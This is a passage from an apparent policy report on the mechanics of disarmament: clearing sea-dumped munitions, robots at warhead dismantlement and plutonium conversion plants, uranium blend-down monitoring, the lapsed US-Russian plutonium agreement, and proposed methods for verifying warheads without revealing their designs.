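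In September 2026 the government gave the contract for that platform to DSTAR, a group of three companies. The German Environment Ministry's *Bundesumweltministerium erteilt Auftrag zur Entwicklung einer mobilen Entsorgungsplattform für Munition im Meer* (2026) describes a floating plant that will both recover munitions and make them harmless. It could be ready at the end of 2028, though in June 2025 a ministry official had told DW to expect it in late 2026 or early 2027. GEOMAR calls the platform "autonomous", which seems to mean that it can dispose of munitions without sending them ashore, so the term is little help in judging how many people will run it.

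Even if it works perfectly, one platform will be too slow to make much difference to the total. Thyssenkrupp Marine Systems, which planned its own bid, expected its design to destroy about 600 tonnes a year. At that rate, ten platforms would need 25 years to clear half of the munitions in the German Baltic. DSTAR's plant may be faster or slower.

No one has a full count of the munitions on the seabed. The Maritime Executive's *Germany Launches Cleanup to Remove Dumped Munitions From WWI and WWII* (2026) reports that the research ship Heincke was on a two-week expedition in October 2026 to map munitions hidden under sand in the German Bight. MarineLink's *Fugro Secures UXO Survey and Clearance Work for German Offshore Grid Links* describes a plan to tow magnetic sensors along two cable routes from 2027 and send remotely operated vehicles to inspect selected targets in 2028. Fugro, the contractor,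 says it won't know the number of munitions until the survey is complete.

### When the owner wants to keep the weapon

Hidden weapons are harder to find than sunken torpedoes because an owner who wants to keep a weapon can move it when searchers approach, bury it deeper or scatter scrap metal around it to produce false alarms. Repeating the search also helps less, because the owner will pick hiding places that the searcher's sensors cannot reach, and every search will tend to miss the same weapons.

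Demining teams in Ukraine face a mild version of this problem. Both armies jam drone signals, and HALO has lost several drones as a result. Russian forces also use the POM-3, a mine that reacts to the vibration of approaching footsteps, and demining teams avoid some villages because of it. Someone protecting a secret arsenal could do more to obstruct a search than the people who laid these mines, who were mostly trying to kill soldiers.

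When owners agree to give up their weapons, finding them is easy because the owners bring them in. In Colombia in 2017, the FARC guerrillas handed almost 9,000 weapons to a United Nations mission under a peace agreement. After a mass shooting in 1996, Australia banned many types of gun and bought back about 650,000. Machines could weigh, photograph, log and crush weapons in programmes like these, and a tamper-proof record might reassure each side that the other's rifles had been destroyed. But fighters decide whether to hand over their rifles mainly based on who will protect them afterwards, and using robots to collect the rifles does not solve that problem. Fighters may also hand in their worst rifles and keep the best.

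Seizing weapons by force is closer to combat than collecting weapons that people hand over voluntarily. In June 1993, United Nations peacekeepers in Mogadishu inspected weapons stores belonging to the faction leader Mohamed Farah Aidid. Militiamen attacked the peacekeepers the same day and killed 24 Pakistani soldiers. Sending robots instead would have spared the soldiers, but Aidid's men would still have had reason to shoot at the robots.

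Ukrainian forces have used machines to disarm people who were still fighting. *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) describes two Russian soldiers surrendering to ground robots and drones in the summer of 2025, while the pilot was miles from the front. The unit's commander said his side took the position without firing a shot and that it was the first capture of its kind, a claim the journalists call hard to corroborate. President Zelensky made a similar claim in a post of 13 April 2026, quoted in Newsit's *Ουκρανία*.

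The soldiers presumably surrendered because the machines could have killed them. An unarmed robot could collect rifles from an abandoned store, but an owner who is present can lock the door, carry the rifles off or smash the robot. To overcome him, the robot needs either a weapon or armed people behind it. In practice, a machine that seizes weapons is therefore an armed actor, and the people it approaches will treat it as one. Existing hardware is already close to this. Euromaidan Press' *40-tonne machine and fleet of robots* notes that most of the technology on show at the 2026 demining event also has military uses.

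Seizing weapons also takes longer than forcing a surrender, because someone has to guard the place while others search, load and drive away. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, told Kottasová and colleagues that ground drones would probably struggle to hold territory. But a Ukrainian army corps says that one of its robots, armed with a machine gun, held off a Russian advance for 45 days.

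A person controlled the robots that took the two Russians prisoner. An autonomous version would have to distinguish someone laying down a rifle from someone raising it, because the laws of war forbid attacking a person who is surrendering. If it judged correctly 95 percent of the time, it would be wrong in 50 of every 1,000 encounters. A false alarm could kill someone who was already giving up his weapon, whereas in a minefield it leads to up to 45 minutes of digging. These errors would arise even if the AI only disarmed individuals and had no standing power to disarm states.

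## How would machines put warheads and fissile material beyond use?

Once a warhead reaches a dismantlement plant, crews have to make it unusable, separate its explosive from its fissile core and convert the core into a form that is hard to reuse in a bomb. Robots have done small parts of this work in the United States since the 1990s. People do the rest and decide when each step begins.

### Disabling a warhead on arrival

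The simplest ways to disable a warhead are to lock a key component, cut wires or take out the batteries, but the owner can quickly undo all of these. Dismantlement is harder to undo, but it can take years and may require more intrusive inspections than the owner will accept. In *A Novel Solution for Disabling Nuclear Weapons*, Robert Kelley describes a method meant to fill this gap. Kelley, an associate fellow at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, belongs to the Uppsala University working group that devised it.

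Modern strategic warheads inject tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, into the pit just before it explodes, which greatly increases the yield. Tritium decays with a half-life of about 12 years, so it sits in a bottle outside the nuclear package, where technicians can replace it regularly. Under the proposal, the two sides would swap this bottle for one of ordinary hydrogen and release the gas into the pit. The hydrogen would turn some of the plutonium to powder and leave the rest full of holes. Kelley expects this to take minutes to hours. To use the plutonium again, the owner would have to take the pit apart and make a new one.

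The method needs little access to secrets because technicians who change the bottle never see inside the weapon, and neither would an inspector standing next to them. Inspectors could also look for signs that the weapon was real by taking a simple radiation reading and checking whether the old bottle gave off heat, as decaying tritium does. Kelley calls the heat useful but not foolproof, so these checks would not replace a proper test of whether the object is a warhead.

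Kelley cautions that early disablement makes verification less urgent and less invasive but does not replace it. He adds that it does not prevent rearmament, because a state could still recycle the plutonium into a new weapon. He would count that as a breach of the treaty, not a failure of disarmament. The distinction is reasonable, but it would not make the new weapon any less dangerous to a neighbouring state.

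The proposal still needs testing, as Kelley reports no trial on a real pit. He writes that a treated pit cannot be used as it is "under any circumstance", but also, less firmly, that it would "likely" produce no nuclear yield. The method relies on tritium, so it might not work on simpler weapons that lack it. It would also leave live explosive around loose plutonium powder, and Kelley does not explain how crews would dismantle such a warhead safely.

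Kelley gives the job to people from both sides. A robot with a fixed program might manage it, since changing the bottle is already routine maintenance. But nobody could reverse the result of a mistaken order, so this would be a poor step to delegate first.

### Taking the warhead apart

The robots at the Pantex plant in Texas start work after people have taken the warhead apart. *Robots Working with Hazardous Materials* (Fahrenholtz and Amai, about 1998) describes three machines that Sandia National Laboratories built for the plant, none of which separates the main explosive from the pit.

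One robot takes apart gas generators, small explosive devices that open a bomb's parachute. Their powder and igniters are so old that they could explode in a worker's hand. The robot unscrews each generator, pours out the powder and removes the igniter while an operator supervises from behind an explosion-proof wall. Sandia National Laboratories estimated that a person could dismantle about one a day and the robot about 24. By the time of the paper, the robot had dismantled about 1,800 in at least nine months. At the estimated speed, that would have taken 75 days, so the robot either ran more slowly or spent much of the time idle.

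Another machine, a modified forklift called Stage Right, moves pits in and out of storage. As more warheads came back from the armed forces, Pantex packed the containers more tightly, which raised the radiation level in the bunkers. The forklift's operator sits in a trailer on the road outside.

The third machine is the pit-handling robot that Sandia's engineers designed around a bowling ball. It is an arm on a 25-foot track that unpacks a pit, weighs it, checks it for leaks and packs it up again. Sandia designed it for seven kinds of pit and four kinds of container. Sandia expected it to be working by the summer of 1998, but according to Ames it started handling pits in 2001.

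Sandia National Laboratories' *Weigh & Leak Check System (WALS)* describes how mechanical locks and sensors keep a robot from moving a pit until it has finished the earlier steps in the right order. A second computer independently monitors the force on the pit, and the robot keeps a log that auditors can check. Sandia considers it a benefit that the robot carries out an approved procedure the same way every time.

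If an autonomous robot chose its own next step, someone would have to show in advance that none of the steps it might choose was dangerous. Engineers don't yet have a settled way of doing this, according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026). It says that nuclear decommissioning already uses autonomy because robots can go into hazardous areas in place of people, but that autonomy also makes a system's behaviour harder to predict. In one of its case studies, the designers of a robot arm for grasping space debris wrote 20 requirements for a safe grasp. Some requirements that the arm seemed to meet in simulation proved harder to meet with physical hardware. A plant that handles pits would need to find such problems before it began operating.

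More automation would not necessarily make dismantlement much faster. NNSA, the part of the US Energy Department that runs the weapons plants, reports that the United States dismantled 12,088 warheads between fiscal years 1994 and 2023 and had about 2,000 retired warheads waiting. In 2023 it dismantled only 69, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*. At that rate the backlog would take about 29 years to clear. In the 1990s, before the pit-handling robot started work, the United States averaged more than 1,000 a year, which would be enough to clear the same backlog in two years.

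*United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* quotes the Energy Department as saying that the pace of dismantlement depends on factors including policy, legislation, the complexity of the weapon, and the supply of qualified staff, equipment and facilities. Robots could help with a shortage of staff, but a government that wants to dismantle warheads slowly will do so whatever equipment it has.

### Turning the pit into powder

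The ARIES production line at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico cuts up plutonium pits, which could otherwise go into new warheads, and turns the metal into oxide powder. The laboratory's *MEGATONS TO MEGAWATTS* describes the powder as an unclassified form that international inspectors can examine, unlike the pits.

*Metal to powder* (Lunn, 2022) describes the steps. Staff use a machine called a pit cutter to take apart pits sent from Pantex. They heat the plutonium in a furnace for up to 48 hours, which turns it into powder. They then blend the powder until it is uniform and seal it in welded stainless-steel cans. The cans go to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, where workers dilute the powder with other materials and package it for burial in salt beds at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico.

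Machines do some of this work. Sandia Lab News mentions an automated canning system on a prototype packaging line at Los Alamos, but Lunn's articles show staff working at a glove box (a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves) and welding containers shut. A robot that handles plutonium safely can also help a state rearm, and the laboratory's newest plutonium robot is used to make weapons. *A helping hand* (Robinson-Avila, 2024) describes this robot, the first in the laboratory's pit production, as an arm that cleans the surface of parts for new pits while staff monitor it and step in if necessary.

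The ARIES line is very slow. It took until late 2019 to produce its first tonne of oxide from surplus pits, according to *ARIES team achieves major milestone in support of nonproliferation* (Lunn, 2020). Its managers hoped for 100 to 150 kilograms in 2022. The American goal was 34 tonnes, and at 150 kilograms a year the remaining 33 tonnes would take 220 years. More furnaces would help, but a faster robot arm would make little difference because each furnace run lasts two days.

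How much the powder reduces the risk depends on who holds it. In a 1996 Los Angeles Times article, *Los Alamos Gets to the Core of Dismantling Nuclear-Weapon Stockpile*, a Los Alamos researcher said that converted plutonium was almost impossible to make into a weapon again. Lunn claims only that conversion makes reuse much harder, especially for terrorists without the necessary infrastructure. Her claim is more convincing because a state with a working pit factory has the equipment and staff to turn oxide back into metal. At Los Alamos, ARIES is in the same building as pit production.

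### Blending down 500 tonnes of uranium

Uranium is easier to deal with because a plant can dilute weapons-grade material with uranium that contains little uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a bomb's chain reaction. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90 percent uranium-235, while most power reactors use fuel with less than 5 percent. Uranium's isotopes are chemically almost identical, so a state would need an enrichment plant to separate them again.

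Under the Megatons to Megawatts programme, agreed in 1993, Russia converted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium into reactor fuel and sold it to the United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) equates this to about 20,000 warheads. Russia had delivered more than 7,000 tonnes of low-enriched uranium by August 2005, according to Benton, Decman and Leich in *TRANSPARENCY*. The last shipment came in 2013. The Los Alamos Daily Post's *20-Year Partnership Converts 20,000 Russian Nuclear Warheads into Fuel for U.S. Electricity* reported that the fuel supplied nearly a tenth of American electricity for 15 years.

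At first, American monitors at the Russian plants could only watch the work and read the operators' records. Later the United States supplied automated equipment, which ran day and night at four sites. *Technical solutions to nonproliferation challenges* explains that each system combined a flow monitor with an enrichment meter, which measured the share of uranium-235. *Blend Down Monitoring System Fissile Mass Flow Monitor Implementation* describes how the flow monitor at the Zelenogorsk plant took unattended readings on three lines, which carried the highly enriched uranium, the material for diluting it, and the mixture. If the uranium-235 entering through the first two lines matched the amount leaving through the third, the weapons-grade material had gone into the fuel. The readings could also trace the highly enriched uranium from its line into the product.

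These monitors are a better precedent for distrustful states than the cameras at Pueblo, which the host installed and steered. The inspecting side supplied the monitors, and they worked for years inside a rival's nuclear plants. But they only measured the blending, which Russia ran, and they could not show how much other uranium Russia had.

The trade also gave both governments a reason to continue, because Russia received money and the United States received fuel that it could weigh and test on arrival.

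### The end of the plutonium agreement

Plutonium disposal has no such market. The United States and Russia each agreed in 2000 to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, and both at first planned to use it as reactor fuel. By the time the US government cancelled its fuel plant in 2018, the estimated cost had reached nearly $48 billion and the completion date had moved to the 2040s, according to the Miami Herald (2026). The United States turned to diluting and burying the plutonium, which was much cheaper.

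S&P Global reports that Russia wanted both countries to use the plutonium as fuel. The technical argument for this is that a reactor consumes some of the plutonium, makes the rest less suitable for weapons by changing its isotopic make-up, and surrounds it with intensely radioactive waste. Dilution does not change the isotopes, so chemists could in principle recover weapons-grade plutonium from the mixture.

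The dispute was also about who had the right to change the plan. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025), a specialist website, calls it one of the relatively rare cases in which the United States was at fault for violating an agreement. The agreement clearly required Russian approval for a new method, and the United States decided not to wait for it. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in October 2016 and ended it with a law he signed on 27 October 2025.

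The agreement never formally took effect because Russia passed a law to ratify it in 2011 but never officially published the law, according to *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts. Putin's 2016 decree also barred any military use of the 34 tonnes. That ban still seems to apply, but another decree could lift it.

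The United States has since returned to the idea of reactor fuel. In April 2024 NNSA's *Record of Decision for the Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2024) confirmed dilution and burial as the method. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Department to stop, except where it had legal obligations to South Carolina, and to offer surplus plutonium to industry. The offer opened on 21 October 2025, six days before Putin signed Russia's withdrawal from the agreement.

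The US Department of Energy has offered industry 19.7 tonnes of plutonium, of which 15.3 are already oxide and 4.4 are metal (IPFM, *US Department of Energy makes plutonium available to industry*, 2025). Only about 7.1 tonnes are weapons-grade, although the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Selects Companies for Controversial Plutonium Transfer* describes all of it as weapons-grade. Negotiations with five companies began on 27 May 2026 and were still under way in late June (Department of Energy, 2026). The companies would pay for the processing plants and for dismantling them afterwards.

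Kovac (2026), in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*, notes that the United States has no reactors that run on mixed-oxide fuel, the usual fuel made from plutonium. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, told the Miami Herald that burying the plutonium was the safest and most secure option and that it made no sense for a private company to take on such a project. In September a lawyer for Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2026) and other campaigners argued that the government needed a new environmental review before changing the programme so radically.

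Plutonium that has been through a reactor would be harder to reuse than diluted plutonium in a salt bed. But the plutonium would first have to be shipped to plants that nobody has built, and it would be easier to steal on the way. The Energy Department has also kept the option of returning some of it to dilution, so its final form is undecided.

### Which steps are hardest to undo

No step is wholly irreversible, so the table ranks the steps from easiest to hardest to undo, based on what a state would have to redo.

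| Step | What a state would have to do to reverse it | How visible the work would be |
|---|---|---|
| Cut wires, add locks or remove batteries | Repair or replace the part | Almost invisible |
| Dismantle the warhead but keep the pit | Build a warhead around the old pit | Hidden inside an existing warhead plant |
| Ruin the pit with hydrogen (Kelley) | Recover the plutonium and make a new pit | Needs a pit factory |
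| Convert the pit to oxide | Turn the oxide into metal and make a new pit | Needs a pit factory |
| Blend uranium down | Enrich it again | Needs an enrichment plant |
| Dilute plutonium and bury it | Dig it up, separate it chemically and make a new pit | Mining and traffic at a known site |
| Use plutonium as reactor fuel | Separate what is left from intensely radioactive waste, then make a pit from poorer material | Needs a heavily shielded chemical plant |
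| Burn blended uranium in a reactor | Replace the consumed uranium-235 by enriching new uranium | Needs an enrichment plant and fresh uranium |

The methods in the middle rows rank close together, and their order depends on the country. Russia has a large enrichment industry and could enrich blended uranium again far more easily than a country that would first have to build a plant. Kelley's method ranks high for something that takes minutes, because the owner would lose the most carefully manufactured part of the weapon. Conversion to oxide ranks slightly higher because Kelley's method would leave the plutonium inside a warhead that the owner still holds.

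A state also has little reason to reverse a disarmament step if it has kept enough material elsewhere. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces says this is the real reason neither country will put its 34 tonnes of plutonium back into weapons, since both have much more weapons-grade plutonium than they know how to use. Even perfect disposal would therefore barely limit either country's ability to build warheads.

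### A 1 percent error on 34 tonnes

Inspectors also need to know that all the plutonium that went into a plant came out in its new form. They compare the two amounts, but every measurement has some error. An error of 1 percent on 34 tonnes is 340 kilograms, enough for about 42 bombs by the IAEA's rough figure of 8 kilograms each. Inspectors could not rule out from the measurements alone that someone had taken that much, although the error would not be evidence that anyone had. To bring the uncertainty below one bomb's worth, they would have to measure the 34 tonnes to within about 0.024 percent.

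The size of the problem depends on the kind of error. Suppose the plant fills 8,500 cans with 4 kilograms of plutonium each, and each measurement is off by about 1 percent, or 40 grams, in a random direction. Most of the errors cancel out, and the typical error on the total is 40 grams times the square root of 8,500, or about 3.7 kilograms. But if a miscalibrated instrument reads 1 percent high every time, the errors add up to 340 kilograms.

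A perfect robot can reduce random errors by placing every can in exactly the same position and recording every reading correctly, but it does not remove systematic errors. If its calibration is wrong, it will repeat the error 8,500 times. Plutonium is also hard to measure. A scale gives the weight of a can of powder, but the amount of plutonium in it has to be worked out from radiation, heat or chemical samples. Some plutonium also stays behind in cutters, furnaces and filters.

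Inspectors can limit the problem by settling the accounts often. At 150 kilograms a year, the rate Los Alamos once hoped for, a 1 percent error is 1.5 kilograms, well short of the amount needed for a bomb. But a host that knew about a constant error could take 1.5 kilograms every year without the loss showing in the accounts, and would have 8 kilograms in less than six years. Inspectors would therefore need independent instruments to check the calibration, and seals, cameras and exit searches to catch removals of plutonium that don't show in the accounts.

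## How can an inspector confirm a warhead is real without learning its design?

Tracking plutonium through a plant is useful only if the plutonium came from real warheads. A state that promised to destroy ten warheads could deliver ten convincing dummies and keep the real ones. Even if a machine cut up the dummies flawlessly while inspectors watched, the state would still have its ten warheads. Inspectors can't sample a warhead as they sampled the waste at Pueblo, so they need another way to confirm that each item is genuine.

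### Testing for plutonium or comparing with a known warhead

The attribute method tests an object for a few properties that a warhead should have. For a plutonium weapon, the test might check whether the object contains at least an agreed mass of plutonium, and whether that plutonium is of weapon quality, meaning mostly the isotope plutonium-239. An inspector who learns only that the mass is above the threshold doesn't learn the exact mass.

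The thresholds have to be loose to protect the design, but loose thresholds let fakes through, as Hecla and Danagoulian (2017) point out in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*. A host could put some weapons-grade plutonium in a container, pass the test and keep the warhead. It would lose the plutonium, but the United States and Russia each have tonnes of surplus.

The template method compares the object with a reference, a warhead or pit that the inspector already accepts as genuine. A lump of plutonium should fail this comparison because its shape is wrong, even if its mass and isotopes are right. But a fake can pass if it differs from the reference only in ways that the detector doesn't register, or if the reference is itself a fake. Each reference also works only for objects of the same design, so inspectors need one for every type of warhead.

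Hecla and Danagoulian would take the reference warhead from a missile. Inspectors would arrive at a missile base unannounced and choose a warhead at random. A state relies on these warheads to deter an attack, so it is unlikely to have loaded dummies. For more confidence, inspectors could take warheads from several missiles and compare them.

This argument is weaker for warheads that have left service. A retired type is no longer on any missile, so its reference would have to come from storage, where a dummy would not weaken the state's deterrent. Many short-range weapons are also kept in storage in peacetime.

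### Keeping the measurement inside a box

With an ordinary detector, either method would give the inspector secret data. An information barrier prevents this by comparing the data internally with the agreed thresholds or a stored measurement of the reference.

Britain and Norway developed a prototype in a joint project that began in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain could not show Norwegians the inside of a real one without risking a breach of the NPT. So in a 2009 exercise in Norway, Norwegians played the nuclear-armed host, British specialists played the inspectors, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. The inspectors followed the mock weapon through its dismantlement. The project did not settle how inspectors could trust a measuring device that had been in the host's possession.

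Several research groups have since tried to avoid part of this problem by designing measurements that never record the secret data.

### A total that always comes to 5,000

Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston borrowed the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, where it lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. Their paper *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) applies it to the comparison between a warhead and a reference.

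In one design, a generator fires fast neutrons at the object, and an array of detectors behind it counts the neutrons that get through. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the raw counts would form a picture of the inside, much like an X-ray. The detectors contain tiny drops of superheated liquid, which neutrons can turn into visible bubbles, and have no electronics. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes each detector to neutrons so that it already contains some bubbles, and covers it so that the inspector can't count them early. Because the host knows the warhead's design, it can work out how many bubbles a genuine warhead will add at each position and choose the starting number that will bring every total to the same agreed figure. That figure was 5,000 in the 2014 simulations, according to a presentation by Glaser (2015).

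Suppose a genuine warhead adds 3,200 counts at one position. The host preloads that detector with 1,800, so the total is 5,000. At another position, where the warhead is thinner and adds 4,100, the host preloads 900 to reach the same total. An inspector who finds about 5,000 everywhere learns only that the object matches the one the host prepared the detectors for.

If a fake adds 10 percent less at the first position, it adds 2,880 counts, and the total is 4,680 instead of 5,000. The standard deviation of a count of 5,000 is its square root, about 71, so the shortfall of 320 is about 4.5 standard deviations. A genuine item would fall that far short by chance about three times in a million.

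Finding smaller differences requires more detectors. A fake that adds 2 percent less leaves one such detector only 64 short, within normal random variation. But if 100 detectors were each 64 short, the combined shortfall would be 6,400 and the standard deviation only about 707, so the difference would be obvious.

The random variation in repeated counts could also reveal the secret. If the host preloaded exactly 1,800 counts every time, only the 3,200 from the beam would vary, and repeated totals would have a standard deviation of about 57 instead of 71. An inspector could use this to calculate the secret 3,200. An earlier paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, therefore requires the preload to vary at random in the same way as a real count.

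A dishonest host could also preload 2,120 counts on the detector meant for the fake, which would bring its total to 5,000. The host therefore has to prepare the detectors in pairs before the inspector chooses which of each pair to use on the reference and which on the test item. If the inspector swaps them, the fake would total 4,680 and the reference 5,320. The inspector has an even chance of exposing the trick in each round, so after five rounds with fresh detectors the host would have a 1 in 32 chance of going undetected.

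Glaser and his co-authors simulated an inspection of a British test object, a set of concentric shells about 19 centimetres across with no nuclear material. The fake version had lead in place of the tungsten. They set the agreed total at 1,000 and chose a test strict enough to fail 5 percent of genuine items, which inspectors would then retest. With 60 to 65 detectors, the test missed the fake less than 1 percent of the time. According to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*, a Princeton-led team later showed that it could compare objects without revealing sensitive information.

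Lead and tungsten are different metals, but a cheat might use a different isotope of the same metal. Fast neutrons pass through most heavy isotopes in almost the same way. Hecla and Danagoulian warn that a host could therefore replace a weapons-grade pit with one made of depleted uranium or reactor-grade plutonium. Glaser and colleagues had proposed extra side detectors to pick up fission neutrons, which would help detect such swaps, but left them out of the analysis in their earlier paper.

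### When a test fails

In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories review the proposal and identify further difficulties. The comparison shows only that the objects match each other, so without a trusted reference among them, they could all be empty containers. The zero-knowledge method also requires the reference warhead to be present at every inspection, so the two sides would have to guard it for as long as inspections continued. With a stored measurement, they would not need the warhead again.

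The host's secrets are also safe only if the test goes as planned. If the generator failed to start, the detector in the example would show only its preload of 1,800, and the inspector could subtract that from 5,000 to learn that a real warhead adds 3,200. If the warhead was slightly out of position, the detectors would show too many counts on one side of each internal edge and too few on the other. Marleau and colleagues add that tiny errors like these could build up over many successful inspections until they revealed something secret.

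Glaser and his co-authors suggest shuffling the detectors before anyone reads them, so that the inspector can't tell where a difference occurred. The readings would then no longer form an image of the warhead, but if the generator failed, the inspector could still learn how strongly the warhead blocks neutrons overall.

A failed test is also hard to interpret, because a real warhead will sometimes fail by chance. In cryptography, a wrong answer shows that the other person is cheating, and a computer can repeat the challenge thousands of times. A warhead measurement might take from tens of minutes to hours, so inspectors can repeat it far fewer times. Marleau and colleagues suggest that a host might even fail a test on purpose, as a threat or to keep others guessing about its arsenal.

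They were more positive about letting the inspector choose the detectors at the last minute. The same approach could work for other kinds of measurement, including those that can distinguish isotopes.

### Using resonances to distinguish isotopes

Each isotope absorbs radiation strongly at particular energies, called resonances. In 2016 Scott Kemp and colleagues at MIT described a test based on these resonances in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*. A beam of high-energy X-rays passes through the warhead and then hits a foil that contains a secret mixture of the same isotopes. The foil re-emits some of the radiation at the resonant energies, and a single detector measures it. The reading depends on both the warhead and the foil, so an inspector who doesn't know what is in the foil can't work out what is in the warhead. The inspector compares readings from the reference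 and the test item at several random angles, using the same foil for both.

Readings from enough angles might reveal the warhead's shape. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, which Kemp co-wrote, reconstructed simple layered spheres from 1,030 simulated readings. The calculation left out the foil and assumed the object was perfectly round with a known centre, so it does not show that the full system would leak the design. An inspection would also need far fewer readings. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* cites earlier work suggesting that two or three random angles are enough to compare objects. It would still be wise for a treaty to limit the number of readings.

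Hecla and Danagoulian used slow neutrons instead of X-rays. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so their arrival times reveal their energies, and the missing energies show which isotopes absorbed neutrons. To hide the shape of the pit, the host puts a block in the beam that is thick where the pit is thin and vice versa. Every neutron then crosses the same total thickness, so the image resembles that of a flat plate. In a simulation, 100,000 neutrons were enough to distinguish weapons-grade from reactor-grade plutonium with a confidence of five standard deviations. Hecla and Danagoulian estimated that a compact accelerator could supply that many neutrons in about 12 seconds. The inspector might learn an upper limit on the mass of plutonium, but the host could set that limit too high to be useful.

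In 2019 Danagoulian and Ezra Engel tested a simpler version with real neutrons. They had no plutonium, so a cylinder of molybdenum and tungsten stood in for the pit, and plates of the same metals served as the secret filter. Measurements of about five minutes exposed fakes with the wrong proportions of the two metals. They also made a box that matched the cylinder when the beam hit it head-on. It passed that test but failed when they turned it by 45 and 90 degrees. The filter has to change with each angle, because otherwise the inspector could compare the readings and work out details of the object.

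The explosive around a pit contains hydrogen, which scatters slow neutrons. In a public estimate for one Soviet design, the explosive would weaken the beam about a thousandfold. For now, the host would therefore have to take the warhead apart out of the inspector's sight and then present the pit for measurement.

In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) replaced the digital equipment usually used to record neutrons with a circuit of about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and transistors, which are large enough to check individually. The circuit counts a neutron only if it arrives within an agreed window of time, and shows the total on a row of lights. The inspector never receives the full spectrum. The name "electric cryptography", used in the team's design files, is slightly misleading because the circuit discards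 information rather than encrypting it, and the encryption comes from a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness.

The team tested highly enriched uranium as the genuine item and depleted uranium as the fake. They counted neutrons at an energy that uranium-235 absorbs strongly and at another where neither material has a resonance, then divided one count by the other. The ratio was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations.

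Those figures come from two days when the neutron generator was stable. On a third day, count rates for the same set-up varied by more than 15 percent, and the uncorrected ratios differed by only about three standard deviations. Measuring one item took between 26 minutes and two hours, because the detector registered only about one neutron per second.

The comparison was also easy, since the two materials were at opposite extremes of enrichment. Inspectors would need about 100 times as many counts to detect a difference a tenth as large with the same confidence, so an hour's measurement would take about four days. A stronger generator would shorten that time. Kowitt and colleagues did not test plutonium, or a fake with the right material in the wrong shape.

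| Proposal | Beam | Evidence | Time per item | What remains secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* | Fast neutrons | Simulated, with later laboratory work | Tens of minutes to hours per measurement, by Sandia's estimate | Shape and material, unless a test fails |
| *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* | X-rays | Simulated, with a laboratory demonstration in 2018 | "Reasonably short" | Isotopes, and also shape if readings are few |
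| Hecla and Danagoulian | Slow neutrons | Simulated | About 12 seconds of beam time | Shape and isotopes, but not an upper limit on mass |
| *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* | Slow neutrons | Measured on molybdenum and tungsten | About 5 minutes per angle | Shape and isotopes, if the filter changes with each angle |
| Kowitt and colleagues | Slow neutrons | Measured on uranium | 26 minutes to 2 hours | The full spectrum, with a foil to hide the isotopes |

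The times are not directly comparable because the researchers used different neutron sources and ran tests of different difficulty. None of them measured a real warhead or pit.

### A neural network instead of a reference warhead

Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing want to do without the reference. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue that inspectors can't be sure a reference is genuine and that it might leak secrets. They propose training a neural network to recognise a warhead from neutron readings. So far they have only simulated the scheme.

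In the simulation, a neutron source causes fission in the warhead's uranium-235. The neutrons from fission pass through a plastic wall to an array of 1,024 bubble detectors. The wall has 400 holes, and the host has filled 60 percent of them with plastic rods in a secret random pattern. With the wall in place, the readings no longer follow the object's round shape, which they show clearly without it. The host changes the pattern between tests but always fills the same share of the holes, so the overall signal strength stays about the same.

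 The researchers labelled the readings from these simulations as genuine or fake, and trained the network to tell the two apart.

One of the researchers' model warheads contained 12 kilograms of uranium enriched to 96.3 percent. Some fakes used uranium enriched to only 49 percent, and others were missing 4 kilograms of uranium. The researchers also simulated loose uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead's. The network accepted it as genuine, as they wanted, which they see as evidence that the network does not rely on the secret shape.

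It also means that the network performs an attribute test. Such tests have always had the weakness that a host could hand over loose uranium and keep the warhead. Lyu and colleagues give no accuracy figure, so it is unclear how often the network makes mistakes or how small a loss of uranium it could detect. The fakes they illustrate gave off noticeably fewer neutrons than the genuine items, so adding up the neutron counts might have worked as well.

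Training the network could also expose secrets. Under the plan, both sides run the simulations together, using data that the host declares. Accurate models of the host's warheads could reveal their design to the inspector, but a network trained on crude models might not recognise a real warhead.

### From the missile to the furnace

Even a perfect measurement can't show that the measured item was the one destroyed unless there is a chain of custody from the detector to the machine that destroys it. The two sides check the container's tag and seal at every handover, and if a seal breaks or a camera fails, the inspectors have to measure the item again. A robot could carry the detector to the container, but the inspectors would still need the seals.

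Some methods work only on a bare pit, so the chain of custody has to begin well before the measurement. Hecla and Danagoulian describe how this might work. The two sides jointly escort the reference warhead from the missile base to the hall that holds the test warhead. The host takes both apart behind curtains, in an area where nobody can carry anything in or out. It puts the pits in marked, opaque boxes and the other parts in unmarked ones. The inspectors then enter, use a Geiger counter to check that the unmarked boxes contain nothing radioactive, and compare the pits.

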